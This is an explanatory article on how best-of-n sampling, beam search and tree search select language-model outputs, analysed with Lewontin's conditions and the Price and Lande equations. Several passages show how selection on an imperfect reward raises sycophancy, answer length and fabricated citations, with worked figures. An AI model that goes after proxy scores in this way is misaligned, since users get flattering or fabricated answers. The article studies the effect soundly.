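# What best-of-n sampling, beam search and tree search actually select for

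## What do best-of-n, beam search and tree search do, and in what sense is it selection?

Best-of-n sampling, beam search and tree search are ways to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. In each, the model produces several answers, or several beginnings of an answer, and a second component scores each one. The procedure keeps the highest-scoring ones and drops the rest or explores them less. Engineers use these methods mostly for mathematics, programming and scientific questions, where a model that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another. The extra attempts take computing time when the model answers, so researchers group these methods under "test-time compute".

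As in plant breeding, keeping the high scorers from a varied group also keeps their other properties, such as length, tone and a tendency to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on flattery in language models, concludes that best-of-n makes undesirable responses more common whenever they are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones.

### The base model and the scorer

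A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. As Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, set out, the probability of a whole output is the product of these:

P(w₁, …, w_T | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(w_T | prompt, w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

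The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs to a prompt, and a program can draw from it at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and when it is near zero, almost every draw is the same. The *base model* is the model that supplies the draws, before any selection, and a *candidate* is any complete or partial output being considered for selection.

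Take a small problem. A shop sells notebooks at 7 dollars each. Mia buys 18 and hands over a 26-dollar voucher. How much does she still owe? The answer is 100 dollars. Suppose (all the numbers in this example are invented) that the base model opens in one of three ways:

- "18 × 7 = 126", with probability 0.5
- "10 × 7 = 70 and 8 × 7 = 56, together 126", with probability 0.2
- "10 × 7 = 70 and 8 × 7 = 56, together 116", with probability 0.3

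It then subtracts the voucher correctly nine times in ten. The output that opens with "18 × 7 = 126" and ends at 100 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Counting both correct openings, a single draw gives the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

The *scorer* assigns the numbers used to choose between candidates. It is often a reward model, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as a function from a prompt and a response to a real number, higher for preferable responses. The scorer can also be a suite of software tests, a second language model asked to check the work, or the probability the base model assigns to the candidate. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step of a solution, so it can score unfinished solutions.

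Suppose a PRM scores the notebook answers. The worked-out solution that reaches 100 gets 0.90, and the one-line solution that reaches 100 gets 0.70. The solution that adds 70 and 56 to 116 and ends at 90 gets 0.80, because the PRM gives credit for visible intermediate steps and misses the addition error. An answer with a subtraction error gets 0.30. Each of these numbers is a *proxy score*. It stands in for *true quality*, which is what the user wants from the output, in this case the right amount. On this problem, the proxy score ranks the wrong answer of 90 above the correct one-line solution.

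Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid, because a reward model learns from a finite set of human judgments and a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to test. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes how, with an imperfect reward, drawing more candidates can lead best-of-n to pick answers that score well but are worse. The size of the gap depends on the subject. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that search works best where a reliable final check exists, such as a numeric checker in mathematics or unit tests in programming.

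### The three procedures

Best-of-n works on finished outputs.

1. Draw n complete outputs from the base model, each independently of the others.
2. Give each one a proxy score.
3. Return the output with the highest score.

With n = 4, the base model might produce the one-line solution twice (scored 0.70 each), the solution that goes through 116 to 90 (0.80), and the worked-out solution that reaches 100 (0.90). Best-of-n selects the last one because it has the highest score. Without it, best-of-n would have selected the answer 90, even though two of the samples were correct. Four draws contain at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.37⁴, about 98%, so the weak point on this problem is selection. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes between generating a correct answer and selecting it. In several fields with checkable answers, the share of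 problems that at least one sample solves grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, but repeated sampling doesn't ensure that the correct sample is selected.

Beam search applies the scorer earlier, to partial outputs.

1. Draw several possible first steps from the base model, score them, and keep the top k.
2. Extend each of the k survivors with several alternative next steps.
3. Score the longer outputs and keep the top k again.
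4. Repeat until the outputs are complete, then return the one with the highest score.

A "step" can be a single token or a whole line of reasoning. In classical beam search, the step is a token and the score is the model's own probability. Wang and colleagues recommend this form for tasks of fairly predictable length, such as machine translation. The newer form uses a PRM to score steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) tests a version that scores N candidates (between 4 and 100) at each step, keeps the best b, and generates N/b continuations from each, for at most 30 steps.

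On the notebook problem, let four candidates compete and two survive. The base model opens with "18 × 7 = 126" twice and with each of the longer openings once. The PRM gives the short opening 0.70, the longer one that reaches 126 gets 0.80, and the one that reaches 116 gets 0.75. Both longer openings survive, and the short one, which was correct, is gone for good. In the second round the opening at 126 leads once to 100 (0.90) and once to a botched subtraction (0.30). The opening at 116 leads both times to 90 (0.80). Beam search returns 100. Neither continuation of 116 had a chance, though, unless the base model had gone back and corrected the sum in so many words. With the model's own probability as the scorer, the survivors of the first round would have been "18 × 7 = 126" and the opening at 116, and the winner would have been the one-line solution. (Particle methods, a close relative of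 beam search, copy partial outputs in proportion to their weights where beam search cuts at a fixed rank.)

Tree search remembers the branches it has neglected and can go back to them. The usual version is Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go and which later became a core part of the Go program AlphaGo. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe four phases, which the program repeats until its budget runs out:

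1. Selection: start at the prompt and follow the tree downwards, choosing a branch at each fork by the rule below.
2. Expansion: where the known tree ends, have the base model write one or more next steps and add them.
3. Simulation: continue from there, usually to a finished output, and score the result.
4. Backpropagation: update the average score and the visit count of every branch on the path.

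At the end the program can return the best complete output it has found. The rule for choosing a branch, called UCT, picks the step a from position s with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Q(s, a) is the average score obtained through that branch so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant the designer sets. The first term is larger for branches that have scored well, and the second grows for a branch while the search visits others from the same position.

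Suppose the search tries each notebook opening once, and the opening that correctly reaches 126 by the longer route scores only 0.30 because the base model then gets the subtraction wrong. The short opening scores 0.70 on every visit, and the opening at 116 scores 0.80. With c = 1, the search next visits those two openings twice each. After seven visits, they have had three each, and the rule gives 0.80 + 0.81 = 1.61 for the opening at 116, 0.70 + 0.81 = 1.51 for the short opening, and 0.30 + 1.39 = 1.69 for the longer one. The search therefore returns to the longer opening on the eighth visit, the base model subtracts correctly, and the search finds the output that scores 0.90. Beam search with the same early score would have dropped that opening permanently.

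The boundary between beam search and tree search is not sharp. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also tests lookahead search, a version of beam search in which the program writes a few steps beyond the one it is judging and uses the score at the end of those steps. With a lookahead of zero steps, it is ordinary beam search.

### Lewontin's conditions

Biologists have a standard test for whether processes like these count as selection. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions.

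1. Variation: individuals in a population differ.
2. Differential survival: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: the fitness of offspring correlates with the fitness of their parents.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and argued that any entities that meet the conditions may evolve, from molecules to whole communities of species.

Best-of-n meets the first condition as long as the temperature is high enough for the draws to differ. It meets the second in an extreme form, since only one candidate survives. It fails the third, because no candidate has offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses a case with the same structure, which he calls Culling. Some individuals die of disease and the resistant type becomes more common, but nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith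 largely accepts the view that culling is part of evolution by natural selection but not sufficient for it. Best-of-n is selection in that limited sense. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the survivors, and only the first part applies to best-of-n.

Beam search meets all three conditions. A continuation contains its whole prefix word for word, which is a stricter form of inheritance than any in biology. However, Lewontin's wording requires fitness to be inherited, and a continuation inherits its prefix's high score only if the scorer's early ratings predict its later ones. Godfrey-Smith points out that an inherited trait is enough for a population to change. If tall parents leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller, whether or not height still helps. Similarly, a beam can fill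 up with the wording of prefixes that scored well early, even when that early score had little to do with the final one.

*GPRM* (2026) compares best-of-8 with a step-by-step search over eight candidates, using the same scorer for both and averaging over six benchmarks. With a scorer that judges each step without considering later steps, the search raised the average from 47.8 to 48.6 and used 8% more tokens. With a scorer that also considers a future trajectory of the solution, the search raised the average from about 50 to 55. It used 61% more tokens than best-of-8, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Still, continuing from selected beginnings seems to have helped little until the scorer could tell which beginnings lead to good solutions.

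Tree search has the same inheritance but a milder second condition, because a low-scoring branch gets fewer visits, and so fewer descendants, instead of being eliminated. Some versions also come closer to mutation in the ordinary sense. Wei and colleagues describe systems in which each node of the tree is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it. *EvoFlux* (2026) goes further by running an explicit evolutionary search over plans for using software tools, in which each new plan changes a parent plan where it failed.

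| In the search | In evolution | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Individual | Close, though in beam and tree search most candidates are unfinished |
| Proxy score | Fitness | Indirect: the score sets a candidate's rank or its visits, and these set how many continuations it gets |
| Continuation | Mutation | Loose: a continuation adds to a candidate and leaves the earlier text alone, while a rewrite can change anything |
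| Prefix | Ancestry | Very close: the text of the ancestor is physically present in the descendant |

Other differences matter less than they first appear to. A person designs the scorer, just as a breeder decides which cows to breed, and Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology. Selection does not require random variation either, so classical beam search can count as selection even though it ranks next tokens without random sampling. Nor do candidates need to compete for a limited resource such as food. Lewontin explicitly denies that scarcity is essential, since two strains of bacteria with more broth than they need still undergo selection if one divides faster. Candidates in a beam do, however, compete for the k places.

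A designed scorer can fail in a way that natural selection cannot. Its score is a proxy for answer quality, whereas fitness in nature isn't a proxy for anything. Selection can therefore find the highest-scoring answer and still give the user a worse answer.

Population size also matters, because luck affects the result considerably when there are few candidates. Biologists call the same effect in small animal populations genetic drift. Wei and colleagues give 16 to 128 simulated continuations as typical for tree search in mathematics, and many beams are smaller. In the notebook example, the opening that leads to the top-scoring answer has probability 0.2, so four first draws all miss it 41% of the time (0.8⁴), before any scoring. The search discards the whole population once it returns an answer, and the next prompt starts from the same base model unless someone trains the model on the winners.

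### Where the laboratories use it

In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic reported sampling many independent thought processes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and picking one, either by majority vote or with a learned scorer. With the learned scorer and as much compute as 256 samples, the model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The released model did not include this method.

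OpenAI sells related products. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents GPT-5 pro as a variant that uses parallel test-time compute, and reports that outside experts preferred its answers to those of the ordinary reasoning version 67.8% of the time. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a parallel setting switched on. OpenAI doesn't specify in either description whether the product picks one attempt, takes a vote or merges several, so calling it best-of-n would be a guess. The "ultra" setting in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is less closely related, because by default it coordinates four agents on parallel parts of a task, which is division of labour more than selection.

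OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, give an idea of how much choosing well among attempts can improve results. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, the model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. A perfect scorer choosing among four attempts would achieve that full improvement, and a worse one would achieve less. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%.

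Evidence about the use of these methods to produce training data comes more from the research literature than from the laboratories' own documents. Wei and colleagues describe a family of systems, including rStar-Math, that run tree search on many problems, keep the reasoning that scored well, and train the model or its scorer on it. Some of them repeat the cycle with the improved model. The outputs selected in one round then shape the distribution that the next round samples from, which gives even best-of-n the inheritance it otherwise lacks.

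## What does the Price equation say about a round of selection?

The Price equation divides the change in a trait's average into the amount due to selection and the amount due to later changes in the survivors. For example, it gives the number of words that a round of selection adds to the average answer, even if length isn't part of the score. George Price published the equation in the early 1970s, at first for changes in gene frequencies, but it isn't specific to genes because its derivation needs only the definitions of an average and of covariance.

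### Covariance

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high in the same candidates. For each candidate, take the amount by which the first quantity exceeds its average and the amount by which the second exceeds its own, and multiply the two. The covariance is the average of these products:

Cov(w, z) = E[(w − w̄)(z − z̄)] = E(wz) − w̄ z̄

E(…) and a bar over a letter both mean the average over all candidates. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if w and z tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The variance of z is its covariance with itself. Dividing Cov(w, z) by the variance of z gives a regression coefficient, the slope of the straight line that best predicts w from z.

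### From an average to the equation

Let qᵢ be candidate i's share of the batch before selection, which is 1/4 for each of four candidates. Let zᵢ be its trait value, such as its number of words. After selection, the candidate and its descendants together have share qᵢ′. The ratio wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ is the candidate's relative fitness, which is 0 if the procedure drops it and 2 if its share doubles. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so relative fitness averages 1. The average trait value of the candidate's descendants, after any extension or rewriting, is zᵢ′ = zᵢ + Δzᵢ.

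Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, starts from the difference between the new average and the old one, and rearranges it:

1. Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ qᵢzᵢ. This is the definition of the change.
2. Δz̄ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σ qᵢzᵢ. Here qᵢwᵢ replaces qᵢ′, and zᵢ + Δzᵢ replaces zᵢ′.
3. Δz̄ = [Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ] + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ. The terms are only regrouped.
4. Δz̄ = [E(wz) − w̄ z̄] + E(wΔz). Since w̄ = 1, multiplying z̄ by it changes nothing.
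5. Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz). The bracket is the covariance.

Take four candidates of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, with an average of 250.

| Words (z) | Relative fitness (w) | z − 250 | w − 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | −150 | −0.6 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.8 | −50 | −0.2 | 10 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 50 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 150 | 0.6 | 90 |

The products average 50, so selection raises the mean from 250 words to 300. If each survivor then grows by 20 words, the second term is 20 and the total change is 70.

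The figures are expected numbers of copies, as in a particle method that copies candidates in proportion to their weights, because no candidate can have 0.4 copies in an actual round with four places. Gardner also averages over possible outcomes, to remove the effects of chance. In best-of-n, the winner has a relative fitness of n and the others have 0. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, works through an example that amounts to best-of-3, in which a shopper picks the best of three apples with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Selection raises the average quality by 0.4. If the shopper's handling has lowered every apple's quality by 0.05, the second term is −0.05 and the total change is 0.35.

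The second term weights each candidate's change by its fitness, so changes in candidates that the search has dropped don't count. Suppose the four candidates each grew by a tenth of their length instead of by 20 words. The average growth across the batch would be 25 words, but the second term would be 30, because the longer candidates have more copies.

Selection can change the set of candidates even when the covariance is zero. If a scorer keeps the candidates of 200 and 300 words and drops those of 100 and 400, the mean stays at 250 while the spread shrinks. Mann addresses this by using the squared distance from the mean as the trait. Its average falls from 12,500 to 2,500, which appears in the equation as a covariance of −10,000. A trait without a natural number, such as agreement with the user, can be coded as 1 where it is present and 0 where it is absent, so its average is the share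 of answers that agree.

According to Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Price's 1970 paper dealt with gene frequencies, and a 1972 paper gave the general form and showed how to expand the last term by applying the equation again within groups. Price's broadest account of selection, which covered non-biological cases, came out only in 1995, two decades after Price's death. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, had found the manuscript among the papers of the biologist W. D. Hamilton. The geneticist Alan Robertson had used a similar covariance before Price, in a 1966 model of culling in dairy cattle.

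Breeders multiply the selection term by the heritability, the inherited fraction of the variation, to predict the next generation. They do this because offspring inherit only part of what made their parents stand out. Best-of-n needs no such correction because it returns the selected text itself.

### Several traits at once

A scorer that rewards one trait also changes every trait correlated with it. For several traits, the part of the change due to selection is

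Δz̄ = P β

Here Δz̄ is a list of changes, one per trait. P is the covariance matrix, with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. The selection gradient, β, lists for each trait the change in relative fitness that goes with a one-unit increase in that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. Biologists call this formula the Lande equation, after Russell Lande. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives it from the covariance term of the Price equation. In 1983, Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate the gradient by multiple regression, which fits the effects of several traits together.

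With only length and quality as traits, the change in length is

Δ(length) = β_length × Var(length) + β_quality × Cov(quality, length)

The first product is direct selection on length. The second is the correlated response, which can be large even when the scorer ignores length.

Suppose four candidates have these values, and fitness depends on quality alone, rising by 0.2 for each point:

| Candidate | Quality | Words | Relative fitness |
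|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 0.4 |
| B | 4 | 300 | 0.8 |
| C | 6 | 200 | 1.2 |
| D | 8 | 400 | 1.6 |

The variance of quality is 5, the variance of length is 12,500 and their covariance is 200. Selection raises average quality by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. It also raises average length by 0.2 × 200 = 40 words, although length does not count toward the score.

Regressing fitness on length alone gives a slope of 0.0032 per word, which might lead an analyst to conclude that the scorer rewards long answers. Regressing on both traits gives 0.2 for quality and exactly 0 for length. This regression can separate the two traits because B is longer than C but worse. In this section's first example, fitness rose in step with length. If quality had also risen in step with length, no regression could have separated their effects.

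By the same arithmetic, a fitness penalty of 0.0032 per word would cancel the 40-word rise in length. It would also cut the gain in quality from 1 point to 0.36, because the better answers in this batch are mostly the longer ones.

Multiple regression can only separate the traits the analyst has measured. If the scorer rewards visible intermediate steps, but the analyst has recorded only length and quality, the regression will attribute some of the steps' effect to length. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) warns more generally that a covariance between trait and fitness could arise because the trait raises fitness, because fitness raises the trait, or because some third factor raises both. With a language model's outputs, an analyst can often name the third factor easily but has trouble measuring it.

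### Why the candidates must answer the same prompt

Best-of-n compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Gardner calls the set within which selection takes place the arena of selection, and for these methods the arena is one prompt's batch of candidates. The covariance should therefore be computed separately for each prompt, even though experimenters usually have scores for thousands of prompts and could pool them.

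This can get even the direction wrong. Take an easy prompt with short, high-scoring answers and a hard prompt with long, low-scoring ones, with two candidates each:

| Prompt | Words | Score | Relative fitness in best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Easy | 200 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Hard | 500 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hard | 600 | 0.4 | 2 |

Best-of-2 returns the longer answer to both prompts, which raises the average length from 350 words to 400. This matches the covariance between score and length within each prompt, which is +2.5. Across all four answers the covariance is −47.5, which wrongly suggests that selection will favour short answers, because it also includes a covariance of −50 between the prompts' average scores and average lengths. That difference between prompts doesn't affect selection, since best-of-2 returns an answer to each prompt whatever the scores.

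The mistake is pooling raw scores. Relative fitness is computed separately for each prompt and averages 1 for both the easy and the hard one, so differences between prompts don't affect its covariance with length. Over all four answers, that covariance is +50, which is the actual change in average length. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before pooling also gives the covariance the right sign.

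The difference between prompts does matter if selection runs across them. If an engineer pools all four answers and keeps the two with the highest scores as training data, both will be answers to the easy prompt. The average length then falls to 150 words, and the hard prompt disappears from the data.

### Does the equation explain anything?

The derivation used only definitions, so the equation holds for every batch and every outcome. Critics regard this as its weakness. In a 2011 book, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield complained that the equation can mislead people into thinking they have built a model. In 2012 the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replied to both that year, agreeing that the equation is a tautology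 and pointing out that he had called it one in 1995. He values it for showing connections that other notations hide. Gardner responds to the football comparison that a child learning the game does need to know that goals decide it. On this view the equation defines selection, and predicting its course requires models with further assumptions.

The more consequential disagreement is about regression coefficients such as those in the selection gradient. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* objects that statisticians use such coefficients to estimate a model's parameters, and that the coefficients become meaningless if the model is wrong. Van Veelen (2024), in *The Generalized Price Equation*, gives an example with two parents. One carries a gene and has two offspring, and the other lacks the gene and has no offspring. The equation holds exactly, with a coefficient of 2,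 but two individuals are far too few to show what the gene does. A single run of best-of-2 has the same structure. If the winner happens to be the politer answer, the covariance between fitness and politeness is positive for that run, but that is hardly evidence that the scorer rewards politeness.

Van Veelen's alternative is a family of equations, one for each statistical model of fitness. The model must contain a constant and a term proportional to the trait z, and may contain others, such as the square of the trait. The analyst fits the model by least squares and replaces actual fitness w with the predicted fitness ŵ. Every equation in the family is an identity, because Cov(ŵ, z) equals Cov(w, z) for every such model, so choosing the one that describes the process requires data.

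*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (Van Veelen, 2025) shows the difference in a simulation. Fitness depended only on the square of a genetic score between 0 and 1, so the true linear effect was 0 and the true quadratic effect was 1. A model with both terms estimated these effects as 0.040 and 0.944. A model with only the linear term gave a coefficient of 0.984, and its version of the Price equation still held exactly. That coefficient also depends on how scores are distributed in the population, and would have been about 0.5 if they had been spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

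This matters for search because picking a single winner makes fitness a very uneven function of the score. If best-of-4 is run on candidates A to D above with a scorer based only on quality, D wins and the average length rises by 150 words. A multiple regression of fitness on quality and length then attributes 83 of those words to direct selection on length, although length doesn't affect the score. This happens because a linear function of quality alone can't reproduce fitnesses of 0, 0, 0 and 4, and adding length improves the fit. Regressing the score, instead of fitness, on the two traits avoids the error here and gives length a coefficient of zero.

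Gardner insists that the Price equation doesn't assume linearity. This is correct for the change in the average, which equals slope times variance however badly the line fits. Van Veelen agrees that even the wrong model gets the direction of selection right. The objection is to reading the slope as a cause or reusing it for another population, and it is decisive for anyone trying to find out what a reward model responds to.

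Frank's 2025 paper defends the equation on different grounds, as a partition of change that natural selection shares with learning algorithms. Frank calls it the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ

The symbol θ̄ stands for the average traits of a population or the average parameters of a learning system. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric M rescales that slope, the bias b collects changes that don't come from selection, and ξ is random noise. In a population, M is the covariance matrix, M f is the right-hand side of the Lande equation, and b is the second term of the Price equation. When the four candidates grew by a tenth of their length, b was 30 words, of which 25 came from average growth and 5 came from the fitter candidates growing more.

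Newton's method, which finds a function's maximum step by step, rescales the slope with a matrix derived from the function's curvature. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, follows a noisy slope. Its popular variant Adam adds its own rescaling and a momentum term, which Frank counts as bias. The comparison makes it easy to see that in selection, a strong force moves a trait very little if the candidates barely differ in it.

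Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so no experiment could refute it. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) adds that such a partition is purely descriptive until someone interprets the coefficients as effects and specifies what stays fixed in the comparison. Frank and van Veelen therefore disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests, since both need an assumption from outside the equation before a coefficient can count as a cause.

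### What a prediction about search requires

Frank (2025) distinguishes between describing a change after the fact and deducing it from a starting population and a rule. Biologists seldom know the rule, but in a search the engineer has written it, so anyone can compute each candidate's fitness from the scores and the number of places.

The rest has to be measured. To forecast how best-of-n will change answer length, we need the lengths and scores of many candidates for the same prompt, sampled from the base model. An average covariance over prompts will predict the average change, but the change for a particular prompt may differ. To forecast the change in true quality, we need a measure of quality that is independent of the scorer. The number of candidates changes how fitness depends on the score, so a covariance between fitness and length from best-of-4 does not carry over to best-of-64.

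For beam search and tree search, the second term of the equation is no longer zero. Calculating it requires measuring or modeling how the base model's continuations change the surviving candidates, which can't be determined from any covariance computed before the extension.

Predicting repeated rounds requires still more information. In the first example, selection raised the average from 250 words to 300. If fitness stays proportional to length and the candidates don't grow, a second round adds only 33 words, because the first round reduced the variance from 12,500 to 10,000. The new average alone isn't enough to calculate this. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* describes two cases in which the calculation can continue. If there are only two types of candidate, their average determines the whole distribution. For a continuous trait such as length, a common shortcut is to assume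 a normal distribution (a bell curve), but a beam of a few partial answers, many with the same opening, may be far from normal.

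## How does best-of-n change the outputs a model gives?

Best-of-n changes the probability of an output according to how its score ranks among the base model's outputs to the same prompt. With 16 draws, the highest-scoring outputs become 16 times as likely, and an output with the median score becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. The same formula gives the change in the average of any trait, and this change is the selection term of the Price equation.

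### The weight on each output

An output's score quantile, U, is the share of the base model's outputs to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. An output with U = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of those outputs. We assume for now that no two draws have the same score, so a draw from the base model is equally likely to fall at any quantile between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed.

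An output at quantile U wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Each of them does so with probability U, so all of them do so with probability U^(n−1). The output could have come up in any of the n draws, so best-of-n makes it

w(U) = n · U^(n−1)

times as likely as it was under the base model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write the best-of-n distribution in this form.

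| Score quantile | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| 1.00 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

With two draws, every output in the top half by score becomes more likely. With 16, only outputs above the 83rd percentile become more likely, and with 1,000, only those above about the 99.3rd.

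The output that best-of-n picks has an average quantile of n/(n + 1), or 94% for n = 16. This is also its win rate, the probability that it beats one fresh draw from the base model, because each of the n + 1 independent draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n.

### The change in any trait

Let g be the trait, such as an output's length, or 1 for flattery and 0 for none. Its average under best-of-n is the base model's average with each output weighted by w, or E(g·w). Subtracting the original average E(g), and using the fact that w averages 1, gives

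E(g·w) − E(g) = E(g·w) − E(g)·E(w) = Cov(g, w) = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves this for any bounded trait and applies it to agreement with a user's false belief. The paper presents the result without mentioning the Price equation, but the result is that equation's selection term. A winner's relative fitness is n. An output at quantile U wins with probability U^(n−1), so its average fitness over the batches it might appear in is n·U^(n−1).

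With two draws, the shift in the trait's average is twice the covariance between the trait and the score quantile U. As the number of draws n grows, U^(n−1) approaches zero for all but the top-scoring outputs, so the covariance between the trait and U^(n−1) depends increasingly on the trait's values in those few outputs.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it)

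where p is the base model's rate. The change is small if nearly all outputs have the trait or nearly none do. There is also a ceiling: no weight exceeds n, so best-of-n can raise the rate to at most n·p. A trait found in one output in 1,000 can reach 1.6% with 16 draws, even if the scorer ranks every output with that trait first. A trait that the base model never produces stays absent however many candidates compete.

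### When the trait and the score follow bell curves

Suppose the trait and the score are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.3. An output whose score is one standard deviation above average then has, on average, 0.3 standard deviations more of the trait. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 1,000 lies 3.24 above it. Multiplying by 0.3 gives the rise in the trait:

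| n | Average score of the winner | Average rise in the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

All the figures are in standard deviations. For example, if the base model's answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, best-of-16 returns answers averaging 353 words and best-of-1,000 returns answers averaging 397.

The first 16 draws add 53 words to the average length, and the next 984 add only 44. Individual answers still vary in length nearly as much as before, because a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of that variation unrelated to the score. At n = 16, the standard deviation falls only from 100 words to about 97, and roughly three in ten answers are still shorter than the original average.

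In this example the trait rises steadily with n, so a test with a few candidates correctly shows whether the trait will rise or fall at any larger n. This depends on a straight-line relation between trait and score, which always holds under the normal distribution but not necessarily with a reward model.

### When the direction reverses

Suppose a scorer gives higher scores to answers with references, and the trait is a fabricated citation. Careless answers often contain one and score badly. Decent answers contain none, but some of the highest-scoring answers rank there because they cite an impressive reference that doesn't exist. Suppose fabricated citations occur in 20% of outputs in the bottom half by score, in none between the median and the 99th percentile, and in 50% of the top 1%.

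The winner comes from the bottom half only if all n draws do, which has probability 0.5ⁿ. It comes from the top 1% unless all n draws miss it, which has probability 0.99ⁿ. The rate of fabricated citations is therefore

0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

| n | Outputs with a fabricated citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 16 | 7.4% |
| 64 | 24% |
| 256 | 46% |

Choosing among the first few draws removes the careless answers, and the rate of fabricated citations falls to its minimum at n = 5. With more draws, the selected answer comes from the top-scoring 1% more often, and the rate passes its original level at n = 24. An engineer who tested this scorer with 16 candidates would correctly find that selection with 16 candidates cut fabricated citations by almost a third. With 256, the rate is more than four times that of the base model.

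The ordinary correlation between the trait and the score quantile wouldn't reveal the reversal either. It is −0.25, which correctly predicts the fall at n = 2 but has the wrong sign for n = 64. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes the same danger in training, where a few outputs with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction that average rewards would suggest.

Scoring a large pool of base-model outputs and weighting them by n·U^(n−1) gives a forecast for any n, but for large n the forecast depends on very few outputs. The effective sample size is (2n − 1)/n² times the size of the pool, so a pool of 1,000 outputs is equivalent to about 121 equally weighted ones at n = 16, and about 8 at n = 256. Before relying on a small-n test for a large n, researchers therefore need to examine the highest-scoring outputs separately.

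### How far the outputs move from the base model

Researchers usually measure the overall strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the base model's. This is the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the selected outputs. It is measured in nats and is zero if selection leaves every output's probability unchanged.

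For best-of-n the factor is n·U^(n−1), so

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln U among winners)

The winner's quantile is below u with probability uⁿ, because all n draws must fall below u. This makes Uⁿ uniform between 0 and 1 among winners. The logarithm of a uniform variable averages −1, so ln U averages −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

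The formula does not depend on the scorer. Choosing the longest of 16 answers and choosing the most accurate of 16 both give a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, so the number measures how strongly the outputs were selected but not what they were selected for. Estimates of KL divergence can also be a poor guide to changes in length. When Gui and colleagues trained a small language model on dialogue and summarization with several methods, some of the resulting models wrote answers almost twice as long as before, which the estimated KL divergence did not reflect well.

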